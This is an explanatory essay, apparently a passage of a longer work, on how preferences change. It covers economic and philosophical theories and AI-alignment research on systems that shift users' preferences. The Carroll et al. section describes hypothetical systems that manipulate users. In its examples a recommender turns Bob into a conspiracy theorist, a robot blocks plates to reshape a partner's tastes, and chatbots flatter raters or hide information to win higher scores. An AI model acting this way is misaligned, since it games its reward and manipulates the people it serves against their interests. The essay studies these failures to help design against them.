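- With two goods, take the curve of baskets that a person finds exactly as good as a given one. The curves for two different tastes either coincide or meet only at that basket. With more goods, there is an extra condition. If improvements lead from *x* to *z* by way of *y*, they also lead there by way of some mixture of *x* and *z*.

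Theorem 2 assumes that there are no circles. It also keeps the first two assumptions and adds that, for any given prices and budget, people's purchases settle at the same basket whatever their initial tastes. Von Weizsäcker proves that preferences must then be conservative and that there is a function *V*, independent of past consumption, for which *V*(*y*) > *V*(*x*) exactly when a sequence of improvements leads from *x* to *y*. *V* also accounts for people's long-run purchases, so a restricted version of his 1971 conjecture is true despite Pollak's counterexample.

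Von Weizsäcker first proves both theorems for tastes that depend entirely on the previous period's basket. He then extends Theorem 2 to tastes that change continuously. To rule out circles in that case, he also assumes that a basket's utility never falls while a person is getting used to it.

To conclude that a higher *V* is better, von Weizsäcker needs one more principle, the Improvement Axiom. Under this axiom, people who know their tastes will change still prefer a sequence of improvements to staying where they are, if they expect the sequence not to circle. If we apply this to societies as well as to consumers, an ordinal utilitarian can then judge the Industrial Revolution. By this test, which does not consider autonomy, industrial society was better if steps that people welcomed at the time could have led to it and no such steps could have led back.

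### The lover of novelty

The theorems don't cover people who love change for its own sake. Elster illustrates this with an example that he takes from von Weizsäcker. Someone owns two goods and always wants more of whichever they have less of. They move through these baskets:

(1/2, 3/2), (3/4, 1/2), (1/4, 3/4), (3/8, 1/4)

At the first step, the scarcer good rises from 1/2 to 3/4. At the second step, the other good is scarcer, and it also rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The person approves of each step but loses half of both goods every two steps. After 20 steps, they have less than a thousandth of what they began with.

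This person would refuse to go directly from the first basket to the third, which has less of both goods. They also regret each step as soon as they take it. Once they have the second basket, they want more of the second good, and the first basket had three times as much of it. Von Weizsäcker calls such preferences "anti-adaptive" and points out that someone could lead such a person in a circle, with each step seeming like an improvement.

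Extreme conservatism can also keep people from becoming better off. Elster imagines someone who cares only about the good they have most of. Offered the same baskets in reverse order, this person would refuse every step, although every two steps would double everything they own.

In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, Christoph Vanberg, another economist, doubts that the Improvement Axiom holds in general. He finds it less plausible for alcohol and tobacco than for the piano. A beginner may be glad to learn to love the piano, but a non-smoker may dread becoming someone who enjoys each cigarette. Vanberg also objects that the axiom concerns whole paths, while *V* ranks only their endpoints. If the city really is better than the village, a government might feel entitled to force villagers to move there, as parents make a child practise the piano. Vanberg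 would instead let people choose for themselves, which doesn't require a single correct ranking.

A government could use *V* without coercing anyone. It could make it easier for villagers to move to the town and let them decide whether to go further. But *V* would then only predict which changes people would accept, and their consent would make the changes legitimate.

The theorems also don't cover possibility-dependent preference changes, such as a worker growing fonder of home because the road has closed. Theorem 2 excludes some lasting changes too, such as the smoking habit that survived the end of a three-week discount, because it assumes that the same prices always lead to the same purchases in the end. Von Weizsäcker acknowledges that when this assumption fails, people may get stuck with a basket that is better than similar ones but not the best they could afford.

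### Present preferences or later ones

A simpler rule is to judge by what a person wants now. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* describes someone with liberal views on immigration who expects to lose them with age. This person can decide now which immigration policy their country will have in 20 years. It seems right for them to choose a liberal policy, because they think their future views are wrong.

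The rule looks worse in another of the post's examples. Someone who loves Disney water parks can pay £100 to join a 20-year waiting list for a new one, but knows that they will have stopped liking water parks by then. Joining would waste the money. A defender of the rule could answer that this person now wants to enjoy the visit, and they won't enjoy it. That answer is less convincing when people disagree with their future selves about something more important than a day out. For example, a worker might sign a binding promise to give a tenth of their pension to charity, knowing that by retirement they will want their children to have the money. The present-preference rule gives no weight to what the worker will want in retirement, when they have to live on the pension.

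If preferences depend on what is possible, the rule can also give different answers on consecutive days. For example, reopening the road to the country lowered the city worker's price for leaving, although the worker hadn't moved. The rule gives no reason to trust the worker's answer on one day more than on the other.

The opposite rule is to judge by later, better-informed preferences. Elster sees some merit in this, because he thinks people who have tried both alternatives deserve more of a say than people who have tried only one. The rule works for the farm labourer if the new preference for the city comes from learning. If it comes from habituation, people would later approve of any transfer in either direction. Elster therefore requires an informed preference to persist after the person loses the thing preferred. Whether a change lasts matters a great deal under this rule, unlike under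 the present-preference rule.

Duration may also explain why people side with different preferences in different cases. Pettigrew (2021) observes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that people tend to side with the earlier preference when a temptation is brief, like the television viewer's. They are less inclined to do so when parenthood changes someone's values for decades.

Even lasting approval can be a poor guide. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to persuade someone to adopt a child. The person comes to love the child and, on learning what the government did, is glad of it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein propose that a nudge, which steers people without removing options, is acceptable if the people it affects approve of it. The government's nudge passes this test. In a later article, Pettigrew credits Paul and Sunstein with identifying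 the problem that people may approve only because the nudge changed their values.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives an example that involves no manipulation. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she gets pregnant now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, the child won't have this risk. She expects to love whichever child she has more than any other child she could have had. So if she doesn't wait, she will be glad she didn't, but this is hardly a reason not to wait.

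### Weighing past, present and future

Pettigrew's own proposal treats a person's past, present and future selves as members of a group who have to decide together. The utility of an outcome *o* is a weighted average:

*U*(*o*) = α₁*U*₁(*o*) + … + αₙ*U*ₙ(*o*)

Here *U*ᵢ(*o*) is the utility that the person gives to *o* at time *i* if *o* comes about, and the weights add up to 1. The person uses their present beliefs to work out how likely each outcome is and picks the option with the highest expected utility.

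In an example from Pettigrew, Aneri can become a conservation officer or a police officer. She now values self-direction too much to enjoy police work, but she knows the job would make her value conformity more. Suppose conservation is worth 8 to her now and later, while police work is worth 3 to her now but would be worth 8.5 after she joined. If her present and future values get equal weight, police work is worth 5.75 and she should choose conservation. She should join the police only if her present values get less than one eleventh of the total weight.

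The formula leaves out what a future self would think of lives the person didn't lead. Deborah compares how much she would value having the first child if she had that child with how much she would value having the second if she had the second instead. The calculation doesn't include the fact that she would never want to swap one child for the other.

Pettigrew bases the weights on how closely the selves are connected. A past self may deserve weight because the person now benefits from its sacrifices, and any self may deserve weight because it shares the person's memories, beliefs or values. People can still disagree about the weights. A future self with very different values may get little weight, even though the choice of standard matters most when values differ that much.

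A more basic difficulty is that the selves' utilities need a common scale. Doubling every utility of the self that Aneri would become in the police doesn't change that self's choices, but it raises the value of police work to that self to 17 and the average to 10, so Aneri should now join. We could set every self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, but this treats someone who cares passionately about everything like someone who hardly cares at all. Von Weizsäcker avoids the problem because he compares baskets only by the tastes a person has at one time.

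Pettigrew also worries that the verdict can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. In his example, adopting a girl called Sophie is worth 2 if we describe the outcome only as becoming her parent, and 0 if we also specify whether she turns out to be an introvert. Not adopting is worth 1 in both cases. But the second calculation allows a one-in-three chance that the parent becomes certain of something false about Sophie, which contradicts the beliefs Pettigrew gives the parent. With consistent probabilities, both descriptions give 2. The verdict can still depend on the description if the weights depend on how the person's life turns out, as Pettigrew allows. He proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of the selves will ever care about.

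Under this proposal, a lasting change counts for more than a brief one, other things being equal, because more of the person's selves share it. The cause of the change matters only if it affects the weights. A prisoner's contentment after years of resignation therefore counts in the same way as contentment with a freely chosen life. Elster's objection to tranquillisers applies too, unless the weights also reflect autonomy.

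### Experiences that people can't value beforehand

All these methods require some idea of how good an outcome would be. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some experiences, a person can't have such an idea beforehand. An experience may teach someone what it is like in a way no description could, and it may also change what they value. Having a first child may do both. If so, someone deciding whether to become a parent can't tell how much they would value it, and their present values might be a poor guide as well.

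One reply is to treat the unknown utility like any other unknown fact, as *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* does. Suppose a childless life is worth 5 to someone. They think parenthood has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to them and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −1. Parenthood's expected utility is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6, which is more than 5, so they should have the child.

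The probabilities would have to come largely from other parents, whose values parenthood has also changed. Paul objects that people who decide this way rely on statistics about strangers for one of the most personal choices of their lives. She suggests they ask instead whether they want to find out what the new life is like and who they would become. That wish can be a good reason to have a child or move abroad, but it can't be enough by itself, because the potential addict is curious too.

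Paul's argument is about having an experience, so it applies most directly to state-dependent changes. A city worker who loses the option of returning to the farm still knows what farming was like, and only has to predict how they will feel about losing that option. Elster's suggestion of trying a new way of life without commitment doesn't help someone thinking about having a child, because they can't try being a parent for a year and then stop.

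## AI systems that change their users' preferences

Parenthood changes people's values without anyone planning it. An AI system that people consult every day can also change what they want, and its developers may unintentionally reward it for this. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a user, Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order some fast food. The developers have to decide whether the assistant should obey her earlier instruction or her later one, much as the potential addict has to decide which ranking to trust.

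The assistant can also change what Alice wants, and therefore which preferences it ends up obeying. If its developers trained it to make her as satisfied as possible in the end, it might learn that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would then be content with a way of life that would have horrified her at the start.

### Adding the user's mind to the model

Researchers usually describe an AI system that learns from rewards with a Markov decision process, which has four parts: the possible states of the world, the actions the system can take, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores every step. The aim of training is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The reward function stays the same throughout, so using it to represent a user's preferences means assuming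 that they never change.

Carroll and colleagues introduced the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) to remove this assumption. It adds the user's cognitive state, θ, which covers everything in the user's mind that affects how they rate the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. At each step *t*, the system takes an action *a*ₜ. The world and the user then move to new states with probability

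*T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ)

A user in cognitive state θ would give this step the score *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θ). θ can be any cognitive state, including one the user isn't in at the time. For example, Alice has an opinion today about the burgers she will eat next year, even if her opinion will have changed by then.

Each step therefore has several scores, and the model doesn't specify which to use. The choice doesn't matter if a single policy is best by the scores of every cognitive state the user could reach. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the case "normatively ambiguous".

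### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can either do nothing or show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he is his natural self at the next step, whatever he was before.

| Who gives the score | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
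| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even when he would enjoy them, while Influenced Bob always wants to see them, even when he would hate them. No policy is best by both sets of scores.

One natural objective is the sum of the scores Bob gives at each moment, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. Suppose Bob starts as his natural self. Over *H* steps, doing nothing earns 10*H*. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, or −100 + 100(*H* − 1) in total.

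| Number of steps | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

No mixture of the two actions beats the better of these plans. A system that looks one or two steps ahead leaves Bob alone, but one that looks three or more steps ahead turns him into a conspiracy theorist, because his later enthusiasm outweighs his initial disgust.

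A shorter planning horizon doesn't always protect users. In another example, clickbait pleases a reader now but makes them distrust the system's later recommendations. A system that plans only one step ahead always shows clickbait to a trusting reader, while one that plans further ahead has a reason not to.

Developers could instead use only the scores Bob gives at the start. The system would then do nothing if he starts as his natural self, but would show him conspiracy theories forever if he starts as a conspiracy theorist. Even if he recovered, it would draw him back in against his wishes at that point. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob for new scores from time to time may not help, since a Bob who is still a conspiracy theorist would ask for more of the same.

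A system that serves a user's initial preferences can also change the user. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps him at it because only his initial preferences count.

### If Bob never changes back

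Bob recovers as soon as the system stops influencing him. In a variation that isn't in the paper, seeing conspiracy theories once would make him a conspiracy theorist for life. The totals in the last table would stay the same, because neither plan involves changing him back. The variation would make a difference if a system influenced him and then stopped.

Imagine that the system shows Bob conspiracy theories once by mistake and then does nothing for nine steps.

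| Whose scores count | Total if Bob recovers | Total if the change is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | −120 | −1,000 |
| Natural Bob throughout | −10 | −10 |
| Influenced Bob throughout | −800 | −800 |

In the original example, stopping leads to one more bad step, after which Bob is content again. In the variation, he resents every step for the rest of his life. The developers must choose between stopping, which follows preferences Bob no longer has, and continuing, which satisfies preferences their own mistake produced. If Bob recovers, this conflict lasts only one step, so the developers can pause briefly to find out whether he will, with little harm to him.

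Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about permanent changes of this kind. Suppose a user has two possible cognitive states, and the system can move them from the first to the second but not back. If the highest achievable average score per step is greater with the move than without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will make the move, provided it plans far enough ahead. In the variation, these averages are 100 with the move and 10 without it. An initial loss in score doesn't change the result, because the higher average outweighs it over a long enough future.

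### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, each of which uses a different selection of scores.

| Objective | Whose scores count | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | The system may turn users into people who are easier to please. |
| Final reward | The user at the end, who scores every step | The system influences Bob even if there is only one step. |
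| Initial reward | The user at the start | The system may lock in early preferences or make the later user miserable. |
| Natural shifts reward | The user as they would have developed without the system | The system can't help users improve on that development, and still pushes the poet into poetry. |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, but the system mustn't alter how they develop | Often the system can do little or nothing. |
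| Myopic reward | The user now, for the next step only | The system still shows clickbait, and can't plan ahead. |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the developers consider correct | The developers may choose badly, and serving that state may change the user into someone else. |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state the user could reach | Often the only acceptable policy is to do nothing. |

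The last objective allows a policy only if every possible version of the user rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among these policies, the chosen one can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. This would permit a language tutor whom the student approves of before, during and after the course. But natural Bob rates any exposure to conspiracy theories below doing nothing, so the objective rules it out, even if influenced Bob would enjoy it very much.

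Some of these objectives resemble existing practice. Developers who train a recommender system to maximise clicks over time use something close to real-time reward, since people click on what they want at that moment. Chatbot developers often ask people to compare answers after reading them, which resembles final reward. A chatbot can then earn a high score by flattering its raters or hiding information from them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are simplified.

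They conclude that each objective either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. Their examples prove that each can fail, but not that the failures are common or equally serious. They also point out that people manage to help friends whose preferences are changing, even without a general theory of how to do it.

### The same numbers with the opposite verdict

Another example suggests that no general objective of this kind could always be right. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. When tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. When energetic, she rates a nudge 100 and being left alone −100. A nudge makes her energetic. If the trainer does nothing, she is tired at the next step.

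Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's with different labels, and the same rules for moving between cognitive states. An objective that uses only this information must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and the trainer to nudge Diana. If they are right, every such objective gives the wrong answer in at least one case.

One could object that the model leaves out relevant facts, such as that exercise is healthy and the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that the argument depends partly on leaving such facts out, but doubt that developers could collect every relevant fact for a system that deals with all areas of life. Still, the example shows only that preferences and the way they change aren't enough to decide the matter. It leaves open whether adding a few facts would be enough. It also isn't certain that the trainer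 should nudge Diana, who may have good reason to want rest.

Testing whether the change lasts wouldn't distinguish the two cases either. Bob's old preference returns when the system stops, and so does Diana's.

### Making the user part of the world

A single reward function might seem able to settle these cases if the state of the world included the user's mind. Bob reading a conspiracy theory while he believes in such theories would then be a different event from Bob reading one while he despises them, and each event would have one score.

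Carroll and colleagues reply that enlarging the state doesn't determine the score, so someone still has to choose it. If the developers give the first event 100 because Bob is enjoying himself, they have chosen real-time reward, and the system will influence him whenever it looks at least three steps ahead. They could instead use natural Bob's standard and give the event −100 because he would be appalled.

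Carroll and colleagues also prove that, once developers have chosen an objective, they can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process with a single reward function. In general, they have to include the whole history of the interaction in the state to do this. As when theorists count a worker's options as part of the worker's state, this redescription is always possible, but it doesn't determine which objective to choose.

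### Options that the system withholds

In a DR-MDP, the user's next cognitive state depends on the state of the world, their present cognitive state and the system's action. The options open to the user are not a separate factor unless the modeller adds them, for instance to the state of the world. Bob's example has only one state of the world, so it can't show whether he would change because he had nothing else to read.

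Carroll and colleagues come closer to such an effect with an example based on the cooking game Overcooked, in which a person and a robot make soup together. The person's cognitive state, θ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much they prefer putting onions in pots to delivering the finished soup on plates. Each onion they put in a pot moves θ halfway towards 1, and each plate they deliver halves it. If θ starts at 0, the first three onions raise it to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Every soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a person who prefers the onion task has more to enjoy. A robot that maximises real-time reward may therefore block the plates until the person starts putting onions in pots.

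The robot takes away an option, but handling onions changes the person's taste, so the change is state-dependent. A possibility-dependent change would begin as soon as the plates were out of reach. To include one, the modeller could record in *s* whether the person can reach the plates, and let θ rise by 0.1 at every step when they can't. The robot would then have a reason to block the plates even if the person stood still.

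The same distinction applies to a news feed that stops showing long articles. Readers may come to like long articles less because they get used to short ones, or because they no longer expect to find long ones. Developers who modelled only the effect of what people read would miss the second cause. They could test for it with a lottery for access to long articles, like the one suggested earlier for city workers who might return to the land.

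### Measuring users while they are still using AI

Several experiments have found that talking to an AI system changes what people choose or say they want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose a chatbot next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. The difference also appeared among people who had originally preferred a human.

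Shi and colleagues asked about the next choice immediately after the conversation, so the effect might have disappeared by the next day. They also report a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. The final survey came at the end of the 28 days, so it doesn't show what would have happened after a break.

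Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its users. They did this with a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity to make its replies warmer or more distant. About 2,000 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. At the last session, people who had talked to a relationship-seeking version rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who had talked to a relationship-avoiding one. Their belief that AI is conscious was also 4.9 points higher.

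### Measuring them again afterwards

Kirk and colleagues also ran a study in which about 1,500 people had a single session with the chatbot. When the researchers surveyed them again after a month without further contact, the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on the wish for companionship or beliefs about consciousness. One session may never have had those effects, so this result doesn't show that the effects of four weeks' use would fade. Surveying the four-week group again a month later would have been a better test.

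Researchers can also test for lasting effects by taking AI away from people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the assistants' websites. Although most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, those in the 14-day group became less lonely than the others and saw more people in person.

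Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the 14-day group still reported less loneliness and less time with AI. ChatGPT records showed no significant difference in use between the groups, but only 326 participants shared them and the estimates were imprecise, so a real reduction is still possible. The evidence that use stayed lower is therefore weaker than in the earlier phone experiment, in which an app recorded lower use for weeks after the payments stopped.

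The one-day group also had a higher dropout rate, with about 66 per cent answering the last survey compared with 76 per cent of the 14-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of giving up AI. Another difficulty is that neither loneliness nor time spent with AI is a preference. Some participants said they asked friends and colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from a chatbot. They may have come to prefer this, or may just have continued conversations that started while the chatbot was unavailable.

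*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found little sign of a lasting habit. Of the 65 people in the chatbot group, 14 (22 per cent) reported using the chatbot after the study ended, and only six were still using it at the follow-up four weeks later. In a comparison group that had played word games, 40 of 65 (62 per cent) went on playing, and 26 were still playing at the follow-up. This counts against the idea that companion chatbots are unusually habit-forming for everyone. It is weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion chatbot themselves, since the researchers chose the activity for both groups.

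The longest follow-up is in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a health care study in which patients could use a chatbot only until their medical visit ended. Three to six months later, access to the chatbot had not changed how often patients sought outpatient care or how doctors practised, but an effect on medical testing remained. A single use of the chatbot may have permanently changed what patients wanted and asked for. Alternatively, patients may have kept consulting other AI tools, in which case their exposure to AI advice never ended.

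### Changed beliefs and changed preferences

A person who chooses AI more often after trying it may have learned something about AI but still want the same kind of support as before. This would be a change in a derived preference. Shi and colleagues' results fit this explanation well. After talking to the chatbot, participants rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher than they had expected to. Those who had wanted a human came to rate it as highly as those who chose AI had at the start. People who had asked for a human and got one, a stranger, found that person less supportive than they had expected.

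Researchers could test the explanation by giving another group the same belief without the conversation, for example by showing them other participants' ratings. If people who believed equally strongly that the chatbot would support them were equally likely to choose it, whether or not they had talked to it, the belief would explain the change. Researchers would also have to consider sour grapes, the tendency to devalue an option one can't have, because someone who asked for a human and got a chatbot lost an option as well as having a new experience. They could test whether the loss alone made human listeners seem less attractive by asking some of these people about their next choice right after they learned they would get a chatbot, before the conversation began.

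Kirk and colleagues' results are harder to explain as learning. People at first found relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Users of the relationship-seeking chatbots still ended the month with a stronger wish for AI companionship than users of the relationship-avoiding ones. That wish should have weakened if they were only learning how enjoyable such chatbots are. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they like less and less. About 23 per cent of participants individually showed this pattern, becoming sadder each week to stop talking to the chatbot while enjoying it less. But a change in beliefs may also have contributed, since someone who comes to think that AI has feelings has a new reason to want its company.

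A DR-MDP doesn't separate these causes, because beliefs and preferences are both part of θ. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change in beliefs alone shouldn't normally count as a change in preferences, but say that existing methods for learning what people want can't reliably tell the two apart. If Bob wants conspiracy theories only because he now thinks they are true, good evidence against them could restore his old preference, but if he has come to enjoy them for their own sake, he might keep reading them even after he stops believing them.

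### Constructive Alignment

Some recent research still assumes that preferences are fixed. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), for example, a person gets better at pursuing their goals over time, but the reward function behind those goals stays the same. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build directly on the DR-MDP instead. They give the user's beliefs a separate place in the model, and also separate the system's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how it presents choices. With *x* for the world, θ for preferences, *b* for beliefs, *a* for the action and *m* for the design, the next step depends on all five:

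(*x*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, *b*ₜ₊₁) ~ *P*(· | *x*ₜ, θₜ, *b*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

Including the design in the formula makes it easier to study the effect of withholding options, because *m* could record which options the system offers. Kanwal and Tran don't develop this possibility.

In their proposal, the system tries to increase the user's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five constraints:

- Inner coherence limits conflict between the user's short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
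- Reflective endorsement limits how much the user regrets the whole course of events when looking back at the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the user's preferences move away from where they would otherwise have been.
- Epistemic integrity forbids the system to make the user's factual beliefs less accurate, where those beliefs affect what the user wants.
- Empowerment requires the system to keep the user's options open when it is unsure what they want.

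Epistemic integrity is the most useful addition, because it can distinguish Bob from Diana. Conspiracy theories make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise needn't mislead Diana. But this constraint can't settle cases that involve no factual mistakes, such as a companion chatbot that makes someone less interested in human company without deceiving them. It also seems too strict as written, since it forbids any expected increase in error, whatever the cause. If a user is about to hear a false rumour from a neighbour and the system can't prevent it, no policy would be acceptable.

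Two of the other constraints, reflective endorsement and inner coherence, give little protection on their own. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because influenced Bob is glad, looking back, that he saw the conspiracy theories. Inner coherence could even favour the assistant that soothes Alice's worries, because her initial conflict between wanting fast food and wanting to be healthy ends if she stops caring about her health.

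Kanwal and Tran's bounded influence constraint limits the distance between a user's expected preferences under the system's policy and those expected under a baseline policy, both at each moment and summed over time. Suppose the baseline is to do nothing, and showing a user, Bob, conspiracy theories once moves his preferences one unit from where they would otherwise be. Over the next ten steps, the sum is 1 if he recovers after one step and 10 if he never recovers. A limit of 5 on the sum would allow the first and forbid the second, so the constraint restricts lasting changes more than brief ones.

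This measure can miss influence because it compares averages. If a news feed is equally likely to push a reader far to the left or far to the right, the reader's expected position may be the same as it would have been without the feed. The measured influence is then zero, even though the reader is certain to change. Averaging the size of the change in each possible future would avoid the problem.

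The choice of baseline also matters a great deal. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor instead of no intervention. By the same reasoning, the baseline for Diana could be a human trainer, and the nudges would then count as no influence. This gives the answer many people want, but only because someone has already decided that trainers are an acceptable influence and conspiracy theorists aren't. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that doing nothing is a poor baseline if the user's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

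They also do not say how to divide preferences into layers, measure the distances or set the limits, and they report no experiments. The evidence they cite on feeds, including a Facebook experiment with 689,003 users, covers effects such as the emotions people expressed, but not whether people's preferences stayed changed after the feed returned to normal. Setting a limit on total influence would need that information, because the total depends on how long each change lasts.

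## Whether preferences trained into AI systems last

Developers deliberately change an AI system's preferences when they train it to favour some answers over others, and they need to know whether later training, or just a long conversation, will undo the change.

Most of the research concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on its context, the text it is given, such as the conversation so far. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text (pre-training), and then on far fewer examples of the behaviour they want (fine-tuning). Ordinary use adds to the context but does not change the weights.

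### Measuring what a model prefers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two events at a time and asked which they would prefer, with "A" or "B" as the only allowed answers. They presented each pair in both orders and usually repeated each question ten times, because a model's answers can vary.

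They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick *x* 84 per cent of the time. The better a function of this kind predicts a model's choices, the more reasonable it is to say that the model has a ranking.

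The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes produced circular preferences. These models also named their highest-utility option when answering over 60 per cent of open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire.

A preference in this sense is a pattern in answers. Strohmaier and Messerli would not consider that enough, since they think of preferences as mental states that cause choices. Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence of an internal cause, because they could predict the utilities from the model's internal activity, and did so more accurately in larger models. But *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a gap between measured utilities and behaviour. Its test keeps a writing task the same, changes only whether success would lead to something the model ranks high or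 low, and measures whether the quality of the work changes.

### What the format of the question adds

Forcing a model to choose can make it appear to have stronger preferences than it does. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the 11 countries from that study. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "no preference" for every pair of countries on a five-point scale that included that option.

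The model may give neutral answers because fine-tuning taught it what to say about human equality, and its forced answers may still reveal a slight bias. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such a preference if asked outright. But if a model calls two outcomes equal whenever that answer is allowed, its forced answers are weak evidence for an exchange rate of ten to one.

Researchers disagree about how much other details of the question matter. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options and put long software logs before the question. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version each stayed highly correlated across these changes. Khan and colleagues found much less stability when they gave five models an opinion survey. Listing the answers in the opposite order, or asking for a number instead of words,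 often shifted the models' answers by more than people's answers typically differ between countries.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) suggests that a model's answers can depend more on the context than on the wording of the question. In the experiment, Llama-3.3-70B compared pairs of countries on six traits, such as beauty and democracy, in five contexts, including a news article, a school task and a Reddit post. Changing the context made a significant difference in 31 of 60 tests, when chance alone would produce about three, while rewording the question did so in 3 of 30, when chance would produce one or two.

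Models also differ in how much their choices depend on the scenario. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave 30 models choices between earlier and later rewards in eight scenarios. In some models, the share of long-term choices varied by more than 20 percentage points between scenarios, while in others it hardly changed. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), which asked models how the outcomes of gambles would feel, found that a single model could give markedly different valuations depending on presentation and context.

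A model's estimates of someone else's preferences can also be inconsistent. If a model estimates that a person would pay £30 for one item and £20 for another, it should also estimate that they would pay £10 to swap the second for the first. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested relations like this and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers.

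Newer models may be more stable. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) compares several generations of models on risky choices, and tentatively suggests that a model is stable when the scenario lets it settle on one rule, such as maximising expected value. Across generations, models came closer to ignoring risk when they could reason before answering or see the bets side by side. But a new version usually has different weights, so comparing versions mostly shows how related models differ, not how one model changes over time.

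These findings make it harder to test whether a preference lasts. A researcher who questions a model before and after retraining has to use the same context both times. Otherwise, the researcher could mistake an effect of the context for a change in the model.

### State and options in a language model

Applying Elster's distinction to language models is an interpretation that the experiments don't establish. On the most natural reading, a model's personal state is its weights and what has accumulated in its context, and its feasible set is the list of options in the question. Training and long conversations can then cause state-dependent changes, and adding or removing an option can cause possibility-dependent ones.

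The boundary between a change in options and a change in context is less clear for the model than for the farm worker. The model receives its options only as text, so any change to the list also changes the context. Researchers can still partly separate the two by changing only the list.

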